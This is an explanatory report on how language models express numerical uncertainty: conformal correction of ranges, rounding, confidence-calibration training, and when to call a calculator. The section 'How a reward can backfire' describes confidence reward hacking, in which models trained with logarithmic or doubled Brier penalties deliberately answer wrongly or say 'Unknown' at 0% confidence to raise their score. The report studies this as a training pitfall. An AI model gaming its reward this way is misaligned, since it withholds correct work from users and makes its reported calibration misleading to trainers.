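A range can miss the correct answer because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. Widening a range is easy, but moving it to the right place requires knowing the answer.

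Models that analyse data with code mostly give ranges that are too narrow. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, tables of invented data and asked for quantities such as the effect of irrigation on soil erosion. The models wrote and ran their own programs to produce the estimates. Their 95% ranges contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and every model did worst on ranges. In about three quarters of the misses, the range was centred close to the true value but was too narrow to include it.

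In other cases the choice of method moved the whole range. On one problem, where the true effect was 0.42, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three attempts because it adjusted for another variable in a different way each time. The standard formula for a confidence interval accounts only for noise in the data. A model that reports only that interval leaves out the uncertainty about the method, which here was much larger than the uncertainty from noise.

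Wide ranges can also be badly placed. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether eight models could predict the performance of various algorithms. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true confidence intervals, yet the median model's ranges contained only 13.9% of the results, while random ranges contained 36.5%. These models' beliefs were themselves wrong, so seeing only part of those beliefs would not explain the result.

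### Correcting a range with past questions

If a model's ranges are always too narrow, a company can measure by how much and widen them. Conformal prediction is a standard way to do this, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. Suppose a company wants 90% ranges for roof repairs and has 19 finished jobs with known costs.

1. It asks the model for a 90% range for each of the 19 jobs.
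2. For each job, it records how far the true cost fell outside the range. A cost inside the range gets a negative number, its distance from the nearer limit.
3. It sorts these 19 misses from smallest to largest and takes the 18th. In general, with n past questions, it takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. If the 18th miss is £80, it widens every new range by £80 on each side.

Widening the range from £900–£1,100 to £820–£1,180 brings the true cost of £1,150 inside it and lowers the interval score from 1,200 to 360.

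If a new job is of the same kind as the 19 old ones, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the misses are ranked from smallest to largest. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest old miss is therefore at least 18 in 20, or 90%. This holds however bad the model's original ranges were.

The method worked well on FermiEval, where coverage came close to the target for every model. At the 99% level, GPT-4o-mini's interval score fell from 238 to 109. Hobor and colleagues used a version that widens each range in proportion to its original width, since one fixed amount would not suit both percentages and salaries. This version brought coverage near 95% for most of their groups of questions. But each group had at most 30 questions for measuring the misses, and with 30 questions the rule for 95% picks the largest miss, so one unusually bad answer can set the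 width of every range.

The guarantee holds only if the new questions are like the old ones. A correction based on roof repairs gives no guarantee for legal fees, and it may fail after a jump in the price of materials or an update to the model. The 90% is also an average over all questions. Ranges for simple repairs could contain the true cost 99% of the time and those for old buildings 60% of the time, and the guarantee would still hold. A user with an old building would have no way to know that their range was less reliable. The method also doesn't add any knowledge to the model, so if the model's estimates are poor, the corrected ranges may be too wide to use.

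A company with no past answers to learn from can use token probabilities to make a rougher correction. Epstein and colleagues read the probability that GPT-4o-mini gave to each possible power of ten and built the range from the most likely ones. Coverage rose from 63% to 85% at the 90% level and from 64% to 90% at the 99% level. The interval score improved at the 99% level but got worse at the 90% level, where the added width outweighed the benefit of fewer misses.

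### Rounding as a quiet signal

People often show that they are unsure of a number by rounding it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models express doubt, notes that listeners usually take round numbers as approximate and other numbers as exact.

Rounding is an ambiguous signal, however, because people also round numbers that they know exactly. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020), a study of the word "around", gives the example of a teacher who knows that 19 children came to class and rounds the figure anyway. A listener who hears "around 18 children" should conclude that the speaker doesn't know the exact number, because 18 is not a round number. A borrower who reads "about £1,400 a month" can't tell whether the model was unsure of the figure or rounded it for brevity, so a warning has to make clear which it was.

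Even so, a rounded answer can be more useful than a precise one. To the nearest £100, the wrong payment of £1,378.79 and the right one of £1,403.02 are both £1,400. The idea is to match an answer's precision to what the model knows, and Yona (2024) applied it to factual questions in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*. If several attempts at a birth date agree on the year but not the day, the model should give the year. When Yona accepted such coarser answers as correct, a method that combined attempts in this way gained nearly 20 percentage points in accuracy.

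*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) scores answers on both precision and correctness. A correct date scores 1 if it gives the exact day, 0.54 if it gives only the year and 0.36 if it gives only the decade. A wrong answer scores −1, and "I don't know" scores 0. If a model is 40% sure of the day and 95% sure of the year, giving the day has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and giving only the year has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 ≈ 0.46, so the year is the better answer.

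Models often have this coarser knowledge but don't use it. When Ellinger and Groh shortened the dates in answers from Ministral 3B, a small model, to just the year, its accuracy rose from 38% to 75%. They then trained four models to choose how much detail to give. All four gave coarser answers more often when their token confidence had been low, so a vague answer from a model trained this way is some evidence of lower confidence. Three of the models gave better answers overall after the training. The largest, Gemma 4 31B, got more answers right than before, but it also replaced many "I don't know" answers with wrong ones.

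These experiments covered dates, places and similar facts. For calculations, rounding helps only if the error is in the later digits, as in the loan payment. A missed or extra carry can change the first digit. If the bills come to £699 but the model gets £799, rounding gives £800.

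## How can a model be trained to warn?

Trainers can teach a model to report doubt by grading its stated confidence as well as its answer. In one experiment, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points after this training, compared with 37 after ordinary training. The method also lowered accuracy by about one point. The gap is usually wider on kinds of questions the training did not cover. Most of the evidence comes from small models and factual questions, and none of the studies trained a model on loans, taxes or doses.

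### Why ordinary training rewards a guess

Many models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0, so guessing never scores worse. A warning adds nothing to the score, so a wrong loan payment of £1,378.79 scores 0 with or without a note about the compounding.

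Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument in September 2025. They proposed an alternative, a quiz that penalizes wrong answers, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold the examiner picks. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses 9. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 90%, so abstaining gives a higher average score when p is below 90%.

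In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by scoring its answers only as right or wrong. The questions came from HotpotQA and required combining facts from several paragraphs. After training, the model stated 90% to 100% confidence in nearly all its answers, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On other question sets, answers in which it stated 80% to 90% confidence were right only about 30% of the time.

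### An early attempt with arithmetic

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) believed they were the first to get a language model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They tested GPT-3, a large model OpenAI released in 2020, on CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic task that they wrote. GPT-3 was bad at many of these tasks in ways that people are not, so it could not state its confidence accurately by copying human expressions of doubt.

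The training set contained about 10,000 additions and subtractions with GPT-3's own answers. Each answer's label was the share of questions of that type that GPT-3 got right. If GPT-3 solved 61% of one type of subtraction, every answer of that type got the label "61%", including the wrong ones. The trained model was then tested on different tasks. The table gives Brier scores as percentages, and lower is better.

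| Source of the confidence | Questions with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model after training | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| The same confidence for every answer | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| Token probabilities, without training | 37.4 | 10.4 |

The trained model did much better than a constant guess on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, but no better on multiplication and division. The multiplication and division result is more relevant to the loan, because compounding is repeated multiplication. GPT-3's token probabilities did better on multiplication and division, so they contained a usable signal that the model's words did not convey.

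Labelling by type also has a built-in weakness, as Lin and colleagues point out. A model that fails most two-digit multiplications would learn to report low confidence in 10 × 10 = 100. Such a label can justify a warning about a kind of calculation, but it doesn't show which result is wrong.

### Training on confidence labels

Later methods treat each question separately. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, had a model answer each question ten times and used the percentage of right answers as the label. If a model got the loan payment right in three tries out of ten, the label would be 30. They then trained the model to state that figure after its answer. They graded only the confidence statement, not the reasoning or the answer.

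The study used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, so its results are evidence about calculations. In Llama-3.2-3B, expected calibration error on new problems fell from 0.21 to 0.06, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81. The model also began to check its work, although no training example included checking. About 20% of its answers contained phrases such as "let me double-check", up from under 1.5%, and its answers were longest when its confidence was lowest. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%.

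Most of that gain depended on correct labels. When the researchers assigned labels at random, accuracy was only about half a point above the untrained model's. When the model had to state its confidence before working through the problem, its accuracy fell below the untrained model's. Jang and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They tested only two very small models, so it is unclear whether larger models would also start checking themselves.

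Answering every training question ten times is expensive. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, need only one answer per question and a record of whether it was right. When a model is about to state a percentage, it gives a probability to each possible number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner uses all of these probabilities in its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

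Here qᵢ is the probability that the model will state i%, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the model has written £1,378.79, which is wrong, and has a 70% chance of stating "90" and a 30% chance of stating "50". The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. If the model were certain to state "10", the loss would be 0.01.

Training pushes the confidence towards 0 after a wrong answer and towards 100 after a right one. Over many similar answers, of which a share p are right, the average loss from a confidence of i% is (i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on i, so the loss is lowest at the percentage closest to p. The model can therefore learn that percentage without being given it as a label.

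Li and colleagues cut the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA from 0.48 to 0.04 with 2,000 answers and four minutes of training on four graphics processors. They also trained Llama to rate answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose internals are closed to outsiders. On HotpotQA, Llama's ratings had a calibration error of 0.11, against 0.26 for GPT-4o's own ratings. On school maths, Llama's ratings were almost useless for picking out errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 (0.5 is chance), so a second model trained this way would be a poor source of warnings about calculations.

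### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the score in reinforcement learning so that it covers both the answer and the confidence:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The subtracted term is the Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one gets 0 − 0.81 = −0.81. At 60% confidence, the rewards are 0.84 and −0.36.

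To find the best q, suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is then

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term penalizes any difference between the stated confidence, q, and the true probability of being right, p. The penalty is zero when q = p, so the model scores highest on average, p², by stating its true probability. A model that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but 0.27 if it states 90%.

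Because p² rises with p, the reward also favours the answer most likely to be right. If the model could give £1,403.02 with a 60% chance of being right or £1,378.79 with a 30% chance, the first earns 0.36 and the second 0.09. The model can't gain by writing a nonsense figure with 0% confidence, because that earns 0 and any real attempt earns more.

This reward is closely related to the quiz of Kalai and colleagues. Tan and colleagues prove that rewards of this kind are equivalent to giving the quiz at every threshold and taking a weighted sum of the marks. A model that states 70% is treated as answering in every quiz with a threshold below 70% and abstaining in the rest, so it can't do well by learning a single cut-off. When Damani and colleagues instead gave a fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining, calibration error on HotpotQA stayed at 0.31.

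The researchers trained one copy of the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the paragraphs it needed to answer them, and another on 15,000 maths problems. They chose problems with numerical answers because software can mark these almost without error. In the table, "similar questions" are new HotpotQA questions for the fact-trained model and maths problems for the maths-trained one. "Other questions" come from sets that the model did not train on. They cover facts, common sense and science for both models, and also maths for the fact-trained one.

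| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Facts | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Facts | With confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | No training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
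| Maths | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | With confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

In both cases, the new reward gave much better calibration than the usual one. On other questions, the calibration error roughly halved but was still large. The model could also still assign high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

Although the maths average doesn't show it, calibration error on GSM8K was higher with the new reward (0.12) than with the usual one (0.05). The model trained with the usual reward was right 91% of the time and stated very high confidence on almost every question, so its confidence happened to match its accuracy. But its confidence was slightly worse than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47, against 0.63 with the new reward), so only the model trained with the new reward could help a user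 decide which answers to check.

The model also had to write an analysis of its doubts before giving a percentage, which might explain part of the gain. When the researchers removed the analysis, calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they added it to the model trained with the usual reward, the error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new reward. The new reward helped a newer model, Qwen3-8B, less, cutting its error on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23.

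### How a reward can backfire

Some penalties give a model a higher reward for being wrong on purpose. The logarithmic score is a natural alternative to the Brier score and is also a proper scoring rule. With it, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), where q is the model's stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model states 50%. The expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is lower than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

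The next table gives the expected reward when the model states its true probability. The last column doubles the Brier penalty.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty | Double Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Giving up earns a higher reward than trying when the model's chance of being right is below about 65% with the logarithmic penalty, or below 50% with the double Brier penalty. This happens because both penalties can exceed the single point for a right answer, whereas the ordinary Brier penalty never exceeds 1. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

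Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game that the model could rarely win. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, so its calibration was almost perfect and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier penalty, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. But when they used the logarithmic penalty on HotpotQA, the model did not learn to give invalid answers, and its accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than with the Brier penalty.

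Tan and colleagues then showed that the problem occurs on realistic questions. They call it confidence reward hacking, meaning that a model answers wrongly or abstains to get a better score for its confidence. These are their accuracy results for Qwen2.5-3B. The factual questions come from HotpotQA with some sources missing.

| Reward | Facts, easy | Facts, medium | Facts, hard | Advanced maths, hard |
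|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63% | 43% | 21% | 42% |
| Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% | 40% |
| Double Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easy factual questions and more than half on the hard ones. This fits the theory, since hard questions are where the model gains by giving up. In some cases it answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. But the double penalty did almost no damage on an easier set of maths problems. The researchers do not settle what determines when hacking occurs.

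Trainers have to check accuracy as well as calibration to catch this problem, because a model that gives up on every question and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Tan and colleagues fixed the problem by shrinking the logarithmic penalty to about a fifth of its size, which kept accuracy normal.

They also designed cautious rewards, which are safe from hacking but punish overconfidence more than underconfidence. These might suit a company that would rather give a needless warning than miss an error. The most cautious of these rewards performed well on most question sets, but on the advanced maths problems it cut accuracy on easy questions from 53% to 33%. Proving that a reward doesn't favour wrong answers therefore doesn't guarantee that training with it will go well.

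### A score at the end or a marker along the way

A useful warning points to the doubtful step, which a confidence score for the whole answer does not do. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compares two ways of training a model to signal doubt. In the first, the model gives a confidence score after its answer, and the training reward is algebraically the same as Damani and colleagues'. In the second, the model writes the word "uncertain" as a special marker during its reasoning whenever a step seems unreliable.

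The marker has its own reward:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

With these numbers, if the answer has probability p of being right, the model's expected reward is 5p − 2(1 − p) for staying silent and 3.5p for writing the marker. Writing the marker therefore earns more when p is below 4/7, or 57%. This cut-off follows the rule from the start of the report, L/(L + c), where L = 2 is the penalty for a silent error and c = 1.5 is the reward lost to a needless warning. For financial figures, a trainer might want the cut-off at 90%, which would mean raising L to 13.5.

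Both methods worked on factual questions. Before training, 89% of the wrong answers had confidence above 70%, and training with the score cut this to 4%. With the marker, the share of wrong answers that contained at least one warning rose from 38% to 59% across six question sets. In a separate test, a probe that read the model's activations helped decide which markers to act on. The combined system flagged 88% of wrong answers, and 83% of its flags were correct.

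The marker appeared at all stages of the reasoning, early enough for the model to look something up before committing to an answer. When the researchers used each signal to trigger a document search, the two systems were almost equally accurate (41.6% with the score and 40.9% with the marker). The score triggered searches on 48% of questions, compared with 61% for the marker.

For a loan calculation, the marker seems more attractive, because the model could place it beside the compounding step. But the study covers only factual questions, and its reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on whether the model marks the right step. Probes have had little success finding the step where a long calculation goes wrong, so a model might well put the marker in the wrong place.

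### From a score to a sentence

Most people don't want a percentage after every figure, so a developer has to turn the score into words. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to do this directly. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how many of the others agreed with each one. They then chose a phrase from a table based on research into how people understand such words:

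| Agreement | Wording |
|---|---|
| 40–55% | possible |
| 55–70% | likely |
| 70–80% | quite likely |
| 80–90% | very likely |
| 90–100% | certain |

A second model worked the phrase into the answer, and the researchers trained the first model on the results. The first model could then produce the right wording in a single reply, without sampling ten answers.

Suppose seven of the ten replies about the loan give £1,403.02 and the other three each give a different figure. Each of the seven agrees with six of the other nine, or 67%, so the training text would label that payment "likely". The other three agree with none, so their payments would get the lowest label in the full table, "impossible". A payment with that label is no use to a borrower, so a developer would do better to have the model abstain or use a calculator when scores are this low.

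The researchers measured how well the wording matched the agreement between samples, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. OLMo2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 before training and 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. Training raised its score to 0.78. Adding a fixed sentence such as "It is likely." at the end of the answer scored slightly lower, at 0.73. All the questions were factual.

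Wording of this kind reflects only how consistent the model is, so the model will describe an error as "certain" if it makes the same one every time. A score trained on right and wrong answers avoids this problem and can also be expressed in words. When Li and colleagues asked their trained model to describe its uncertainty, it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". GPT-4o then converted the phrases back into percentages. On school maths, the converted percentages had an AUROC of 0.69, almost the same as the 0.70 for percentages the model stated directly.

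A borrower who reads "likely" still doesn't know what may be wrong or how to check it. The analysis that Damani and colleagues required comes closest to supplying a reason, but that reason can be wrong. In one of their examples, a problem asked how many different films five friends had watched in total, given that some had watched films together. The model answered 71 with 60% confidence, when the correct answer was 63. That amount of doubt was reasonable, but the analysis attributed it to an ambiguous phrase in the question, when the model had actually counted some of the shared films more than once.

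This can happen because the reward depends on the answer and the percentage but not on the reason, so a model can get the full reward for its confidence while giving the wrong reason for it. Damani and colleagues got more specific analyses by first training the model on 500 examples written by a stronger model, but they did not measure how often the reasons were right.

A developer could reduce the risk by using the score only to decide whether to warn, and taking the reason for the warning from facts that software can confirm. If the score for the loan payment is 60% and the record contains no tool call, the reply could read: "I'm only about 60% sure of £1,378.79. I worked it out without a calculator, so it's worth checking with a repayment calculator before you rely on it."

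### Does the training cost accuracy?

With a sound reward, training a model to doubt itself usually reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. Damani and colleagues found that accuracy on questions similar to the training ones was 0.2 to 0.9 points lower than with right-or-wrong scoring. On other questions, it was 2.3 points higher after training on facts and 1.6 points lower after training on maths. Eikema and colleagues report losses of 0.5 to 3.6 points.

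Some reported accuracy gains also need careful interpretation. In the marker study, accuracy rose from 18% to 29% after training, but the share of replies that ended with an answer in the required form also rose, from 59% to almost 100%. Much of the accuracy gain may come from that second increase alone.

Damani and colleagues saw a larger drop in accuracy when they trained a model on the 500 written analyses before using the confidence reward on maths problems. This model got only 43.8% of non-maths questions right, compared with 52.5% for the model trained with the usual reward. It often found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Instructing it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%.

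A company can also avoid the risk altogether by keeping the two tasks separate. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) let the original model write its answer, then switch on a small set of additional weights that they trained only to judge that answer. The training doesn't change the answer, though producing the rating takes some extra computation.

### Does it work on unfamiliar kinds of number?

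Users ask about far more kinds of number than any training set can cover, so the best available test is to train a model on one kind of question and measure its confidence on another. All the tests in this table measure confidence on maths problems, and in most of them the model learned to state its confidence from factual questions alone.

| Source | Model | Trained on | Tested on | Calibration error, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
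|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | School maths | Competition maths | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| Jang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | School maths | Competition maths | 0.38 → 0.26 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | School maths | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.50 → 0.70 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Facts | School maths | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.51 → 0.58 |
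| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Facts | Competition maths | 0.49 → 0.19 | 0.59 → 0.72 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Facts | School maths | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.52 → 0.74 |
| Jenane and colleagues, Brier reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Facts | School maths | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.67 |
| Jenane and colleagues, entropy reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Facts | School maths | 0.32 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.67 |

The training carries over, but the order of the ratings carries over more reliably than their size. AUROC rose in seven of the eight rows, sometimes from near chance to a useful level, even when calibration error hardly changed. A model trained on facts can therefore learn to rate its wrong sums lower than its right ones while its percentages are still far from accurate.

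A model can also be underconfident, which would lead to needless warnings. After training on facts, Damani's model got 86% of the school maths problems right and had a calibration error of 0.20. Only 14% of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.14 of that error, and the rest must be underconfidence.

Jenane and colleagues got by far the best calibration by rewarding the model for stating a figure close to an estimate of its probability of error. They made this estimate by sampling several answers to each training question, measuring how much the answers varied, and converting that variation into a probability using questions with known answers. A reward based on whether a single answer was right or wrong left the calibration error on school maths as high as before. The result is promising, but it comes from one model and one set of maths problems.

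None of these tests closely matches everyday questions about figures. School maths problems supply every fact the model needs, and the trained models other than GPT-3 have at most 13 billion parameters. The studies also mark each answer as right or wrong, though a cost estimate can be nearly right. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work, and none of the studies trains a model to give a range.

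The order of the model's confidence ratings carries over better than their exact values, so a company can correct much of the remaining error itself. It could collect a few hundred of the model's answers about loans, check them with a calculator, and see how often the answers at each confidence level are right. If answers rated 60% are right 95% of the time, they probably don't need a warning. If instead answers rated 90% are right only 70% of the time, they do need one.

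## When should a model hand a calculation to a tool?

A model should use a calculator for almost any calculation that matters to the user, because a call uses few resources and a wrong number can do a lot of harm. In tests from May 2026, a calculator brought five of seven models to at least 95% accuracy on long multiplications. It helped much less with word problems, where models often go wrong before they reach the arithmetic. The models were also poor judges of when they needed the calculator. Even when a model does use a tool, the number it gets back can still be wrong.

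### A rule for calling a tool

Let p be the chance that the model gets the number right by itself and t the chance that it does so with the tool. Let L be the loss from an error and c the cost of the call, including any fee and the wait. Without the tool, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. With the tool, it is (1 − t)L + c. The call is worthwhile when the tool makes the expected loss smaller, which simplifies to:

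(t − p) × L > c

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting the loan payment right unaided and a 98% chance with a calculator. The remaining 2% allows for a wrong formula or a copying slip. If the borrower would notice a wrong payment after one month, the error costs £24.23, so calling the calculator is worth 0.38 × £24.23 = £9.21. Even if the call costs as much as 1p, the model should make it whenever the calculator improves its chances by more than 0.04 percentage points.

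With a tool this cheap, the model doesn't need an accurate estimate of p. If it is overconfident and puts p at 90%, the estimated value of the call is still £1.94, far more than the penny it costs. Calibration matters most when tools are expensive. If the tool were a paid data service that charged £5, a model that correctly put p at 60% would make the call, but the overconfident one would skip it.

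The rule also excludes some calls. A model doesn't need a calculator for 10% of £50, because p and t are both close to 1. If a model uses a tool so badly that t is below p, even a free call does harm.

### How seven models used a calculator

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the decision to use a tool into need, utility and affordability. A model has a true need for a tool if it can't answer acceptably without one. Utility is the change in the score when the model uses the tool, and affordability is whether that gain justifies the cost. Utility can't exceed need, since a tool can't improve an answer that would have been right anyway.

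The researchers ran each question under three conditions. The model had no tool, had to use the tool, or decided for itself. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether a call would have helped, and the third shows whether the model made it. They used three calculator tasks:

- 1,319 school-style word problems with very large numbers in place of the original small ones, such as a robe that takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white.
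- 1,000 products of several numbers with up to four digits each, such as 635 × 270 × 229 × 850 × 13.
- 1,000 squares of a single number with 4 to 40 digits.

The table shows the share of right answers without the calculator and then with compulsory use of it.

| Model | Word problems | Products | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72% → 75% | 99% → 100% | 81% → 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% → 64% | 90% → 100% | 11% → 100% |
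| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62% → 57% | 42% → 100% | 1% → 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 60% → 56% | 78% → 100% | 0% → 95% |
| Gemma3-27B | 59% → 55% | 42% → 100% | 1% → 100% |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 52% → 28% | 31% → 29% | 0% → 66% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 18% → 2% | 17% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

When GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, could choose whether to use the calculator, it did so for 66% of the products, though it hardly needed to. It also used the calculator for every square, where it did need help, and got them all right.

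GPT-5.5 made worse choices on the word problems. A perfect policy, chosen with hindsight, would have called the calculator on about 4% of the problems and got 76% right. GPT-5.5 called it on 29% and got 73% right, so at least 25 of every 29 calls didn't help. Wu and colleagues report that it also skipped many calls that would have helped. The differences in score are small, and some may be due to chance, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run.

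Asking a model whether it needs help doesn't settle when it should use a tool. On the word problems, GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing help, and it sometimes called the calculator after reporting that it needed none.

For Llama3.2-3B, t was below p. On the word problems, requiring the model to use the calculator corrected 10 wrong answers but made 219 correct answers wrong. The calculator worked, but the model could not use it properly. Developers should therefore measure t for each model rather than assume it is close to 1.

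### Why a calculator helps less with word problems

To answer a word problem, a model must choose the right calculation and carry it out. If it chooses correctly 75% of the time and its arithmetic is right 96% of the time, it gets 72% of problems right (0.75 × 0.96). Perfect arithmetic would raise that only to 75%. These two rates are invented to match GPT-5.5's scores, but they show why a calculator can improve the score so little. When a question only asks for a multiplication, the calculation is already chosen, so nearly every error is in the arithmetic.

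Using the calculator also adds steps that can fail. The model has to write a valid expression, read the result and fit it into the rest of the solution. All six open models did worse on the word problems when they had to use the calculator this way. Wu and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short. A word problem written for small numbers can also become absurd with millions in it, which may have caused errors.

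The loan question lies between these tasks. It states every input, but the model has to know the formula and divide the annual rate by twelve.

For a figure recalled from memory, such as the current average mortgage rate, the right tool is a search engine, but its results can mislead the model. On 314 short factual questions, requiring web search raised the scores of the six open models by 25 to 48 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.5's from 65% to 57%. When search was optional, GPT-5.5 used it on about half the questions and scored 66%.

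### Asking a model to make fewer calls

Developers who pay for each tool call often want fewer of them. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions can reduce unnecessary calls. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 simulated environments in which a model can calculate, look something up or run a procedure such as code. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. An easy calculation is 20 + 20, and a hard one is multiplying two numbers in the billions. Without tools, the six models got an average of 69% of the easy tasks right, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

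The models called tools far too often when they had no instructions about when to use them. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, about two per task.

Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced calls, including ones the models needed. Each call avoided on a hard task reduced accuracy nearly three times as much as one avoided on an easy task.

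Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool somewhat improved the Qwen models but made the Llama models much worse. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool but never made a valid call.

Models can also be poor at keeping to a budget. When Wu and colleagues gave models a price per search and a $10,000 budget, most overspent, even when the prompt stated how many calls remained. When the models had to work out the remaining number themselves, none controlled its spending. Tracking a budget is a calculation, so the software around the model should do it.

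### Reading the need for a tool from hidden states

Both studies then trained probes on the models' hidden states to predict when a model needs a tool. When2Tool labeled each task by whether the model failed it without tools, and applied the probe before the model began to answer. AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the six models.

Sun, Liu and colleagues used this signal to steer the models. If the probe predicted that a model could manage alone, their software started the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it started the reply with a sentence saying the model needed a tool. The model then continued the reply and could still reverse that decision. The table compares this method with the instructions, averaged over the six models. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

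| Method | Change in calls per task | Accuracy, easy tasks | Accuracy, hard tasks | Accuracy, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.06 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −1.0 |
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −0.46 | −6.3 | −11.1 | −8.4 |
| "Do not use any tools" | −0.71 | −18.1 | −41.4 | −28.7 |
| Probe and opening sentence | −0.48 | −1.1 | −0.8 | −1.7 |

The probe method cut tool calls by 38% and lost 1.7 points on average, but the results varied widely by model. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. The four Qwen models ranged from a loss of about 4 points to a tiny gain. The Llama models often did not follow the opening sentence, so a developer would have to test the method on the specific model they plan to use.

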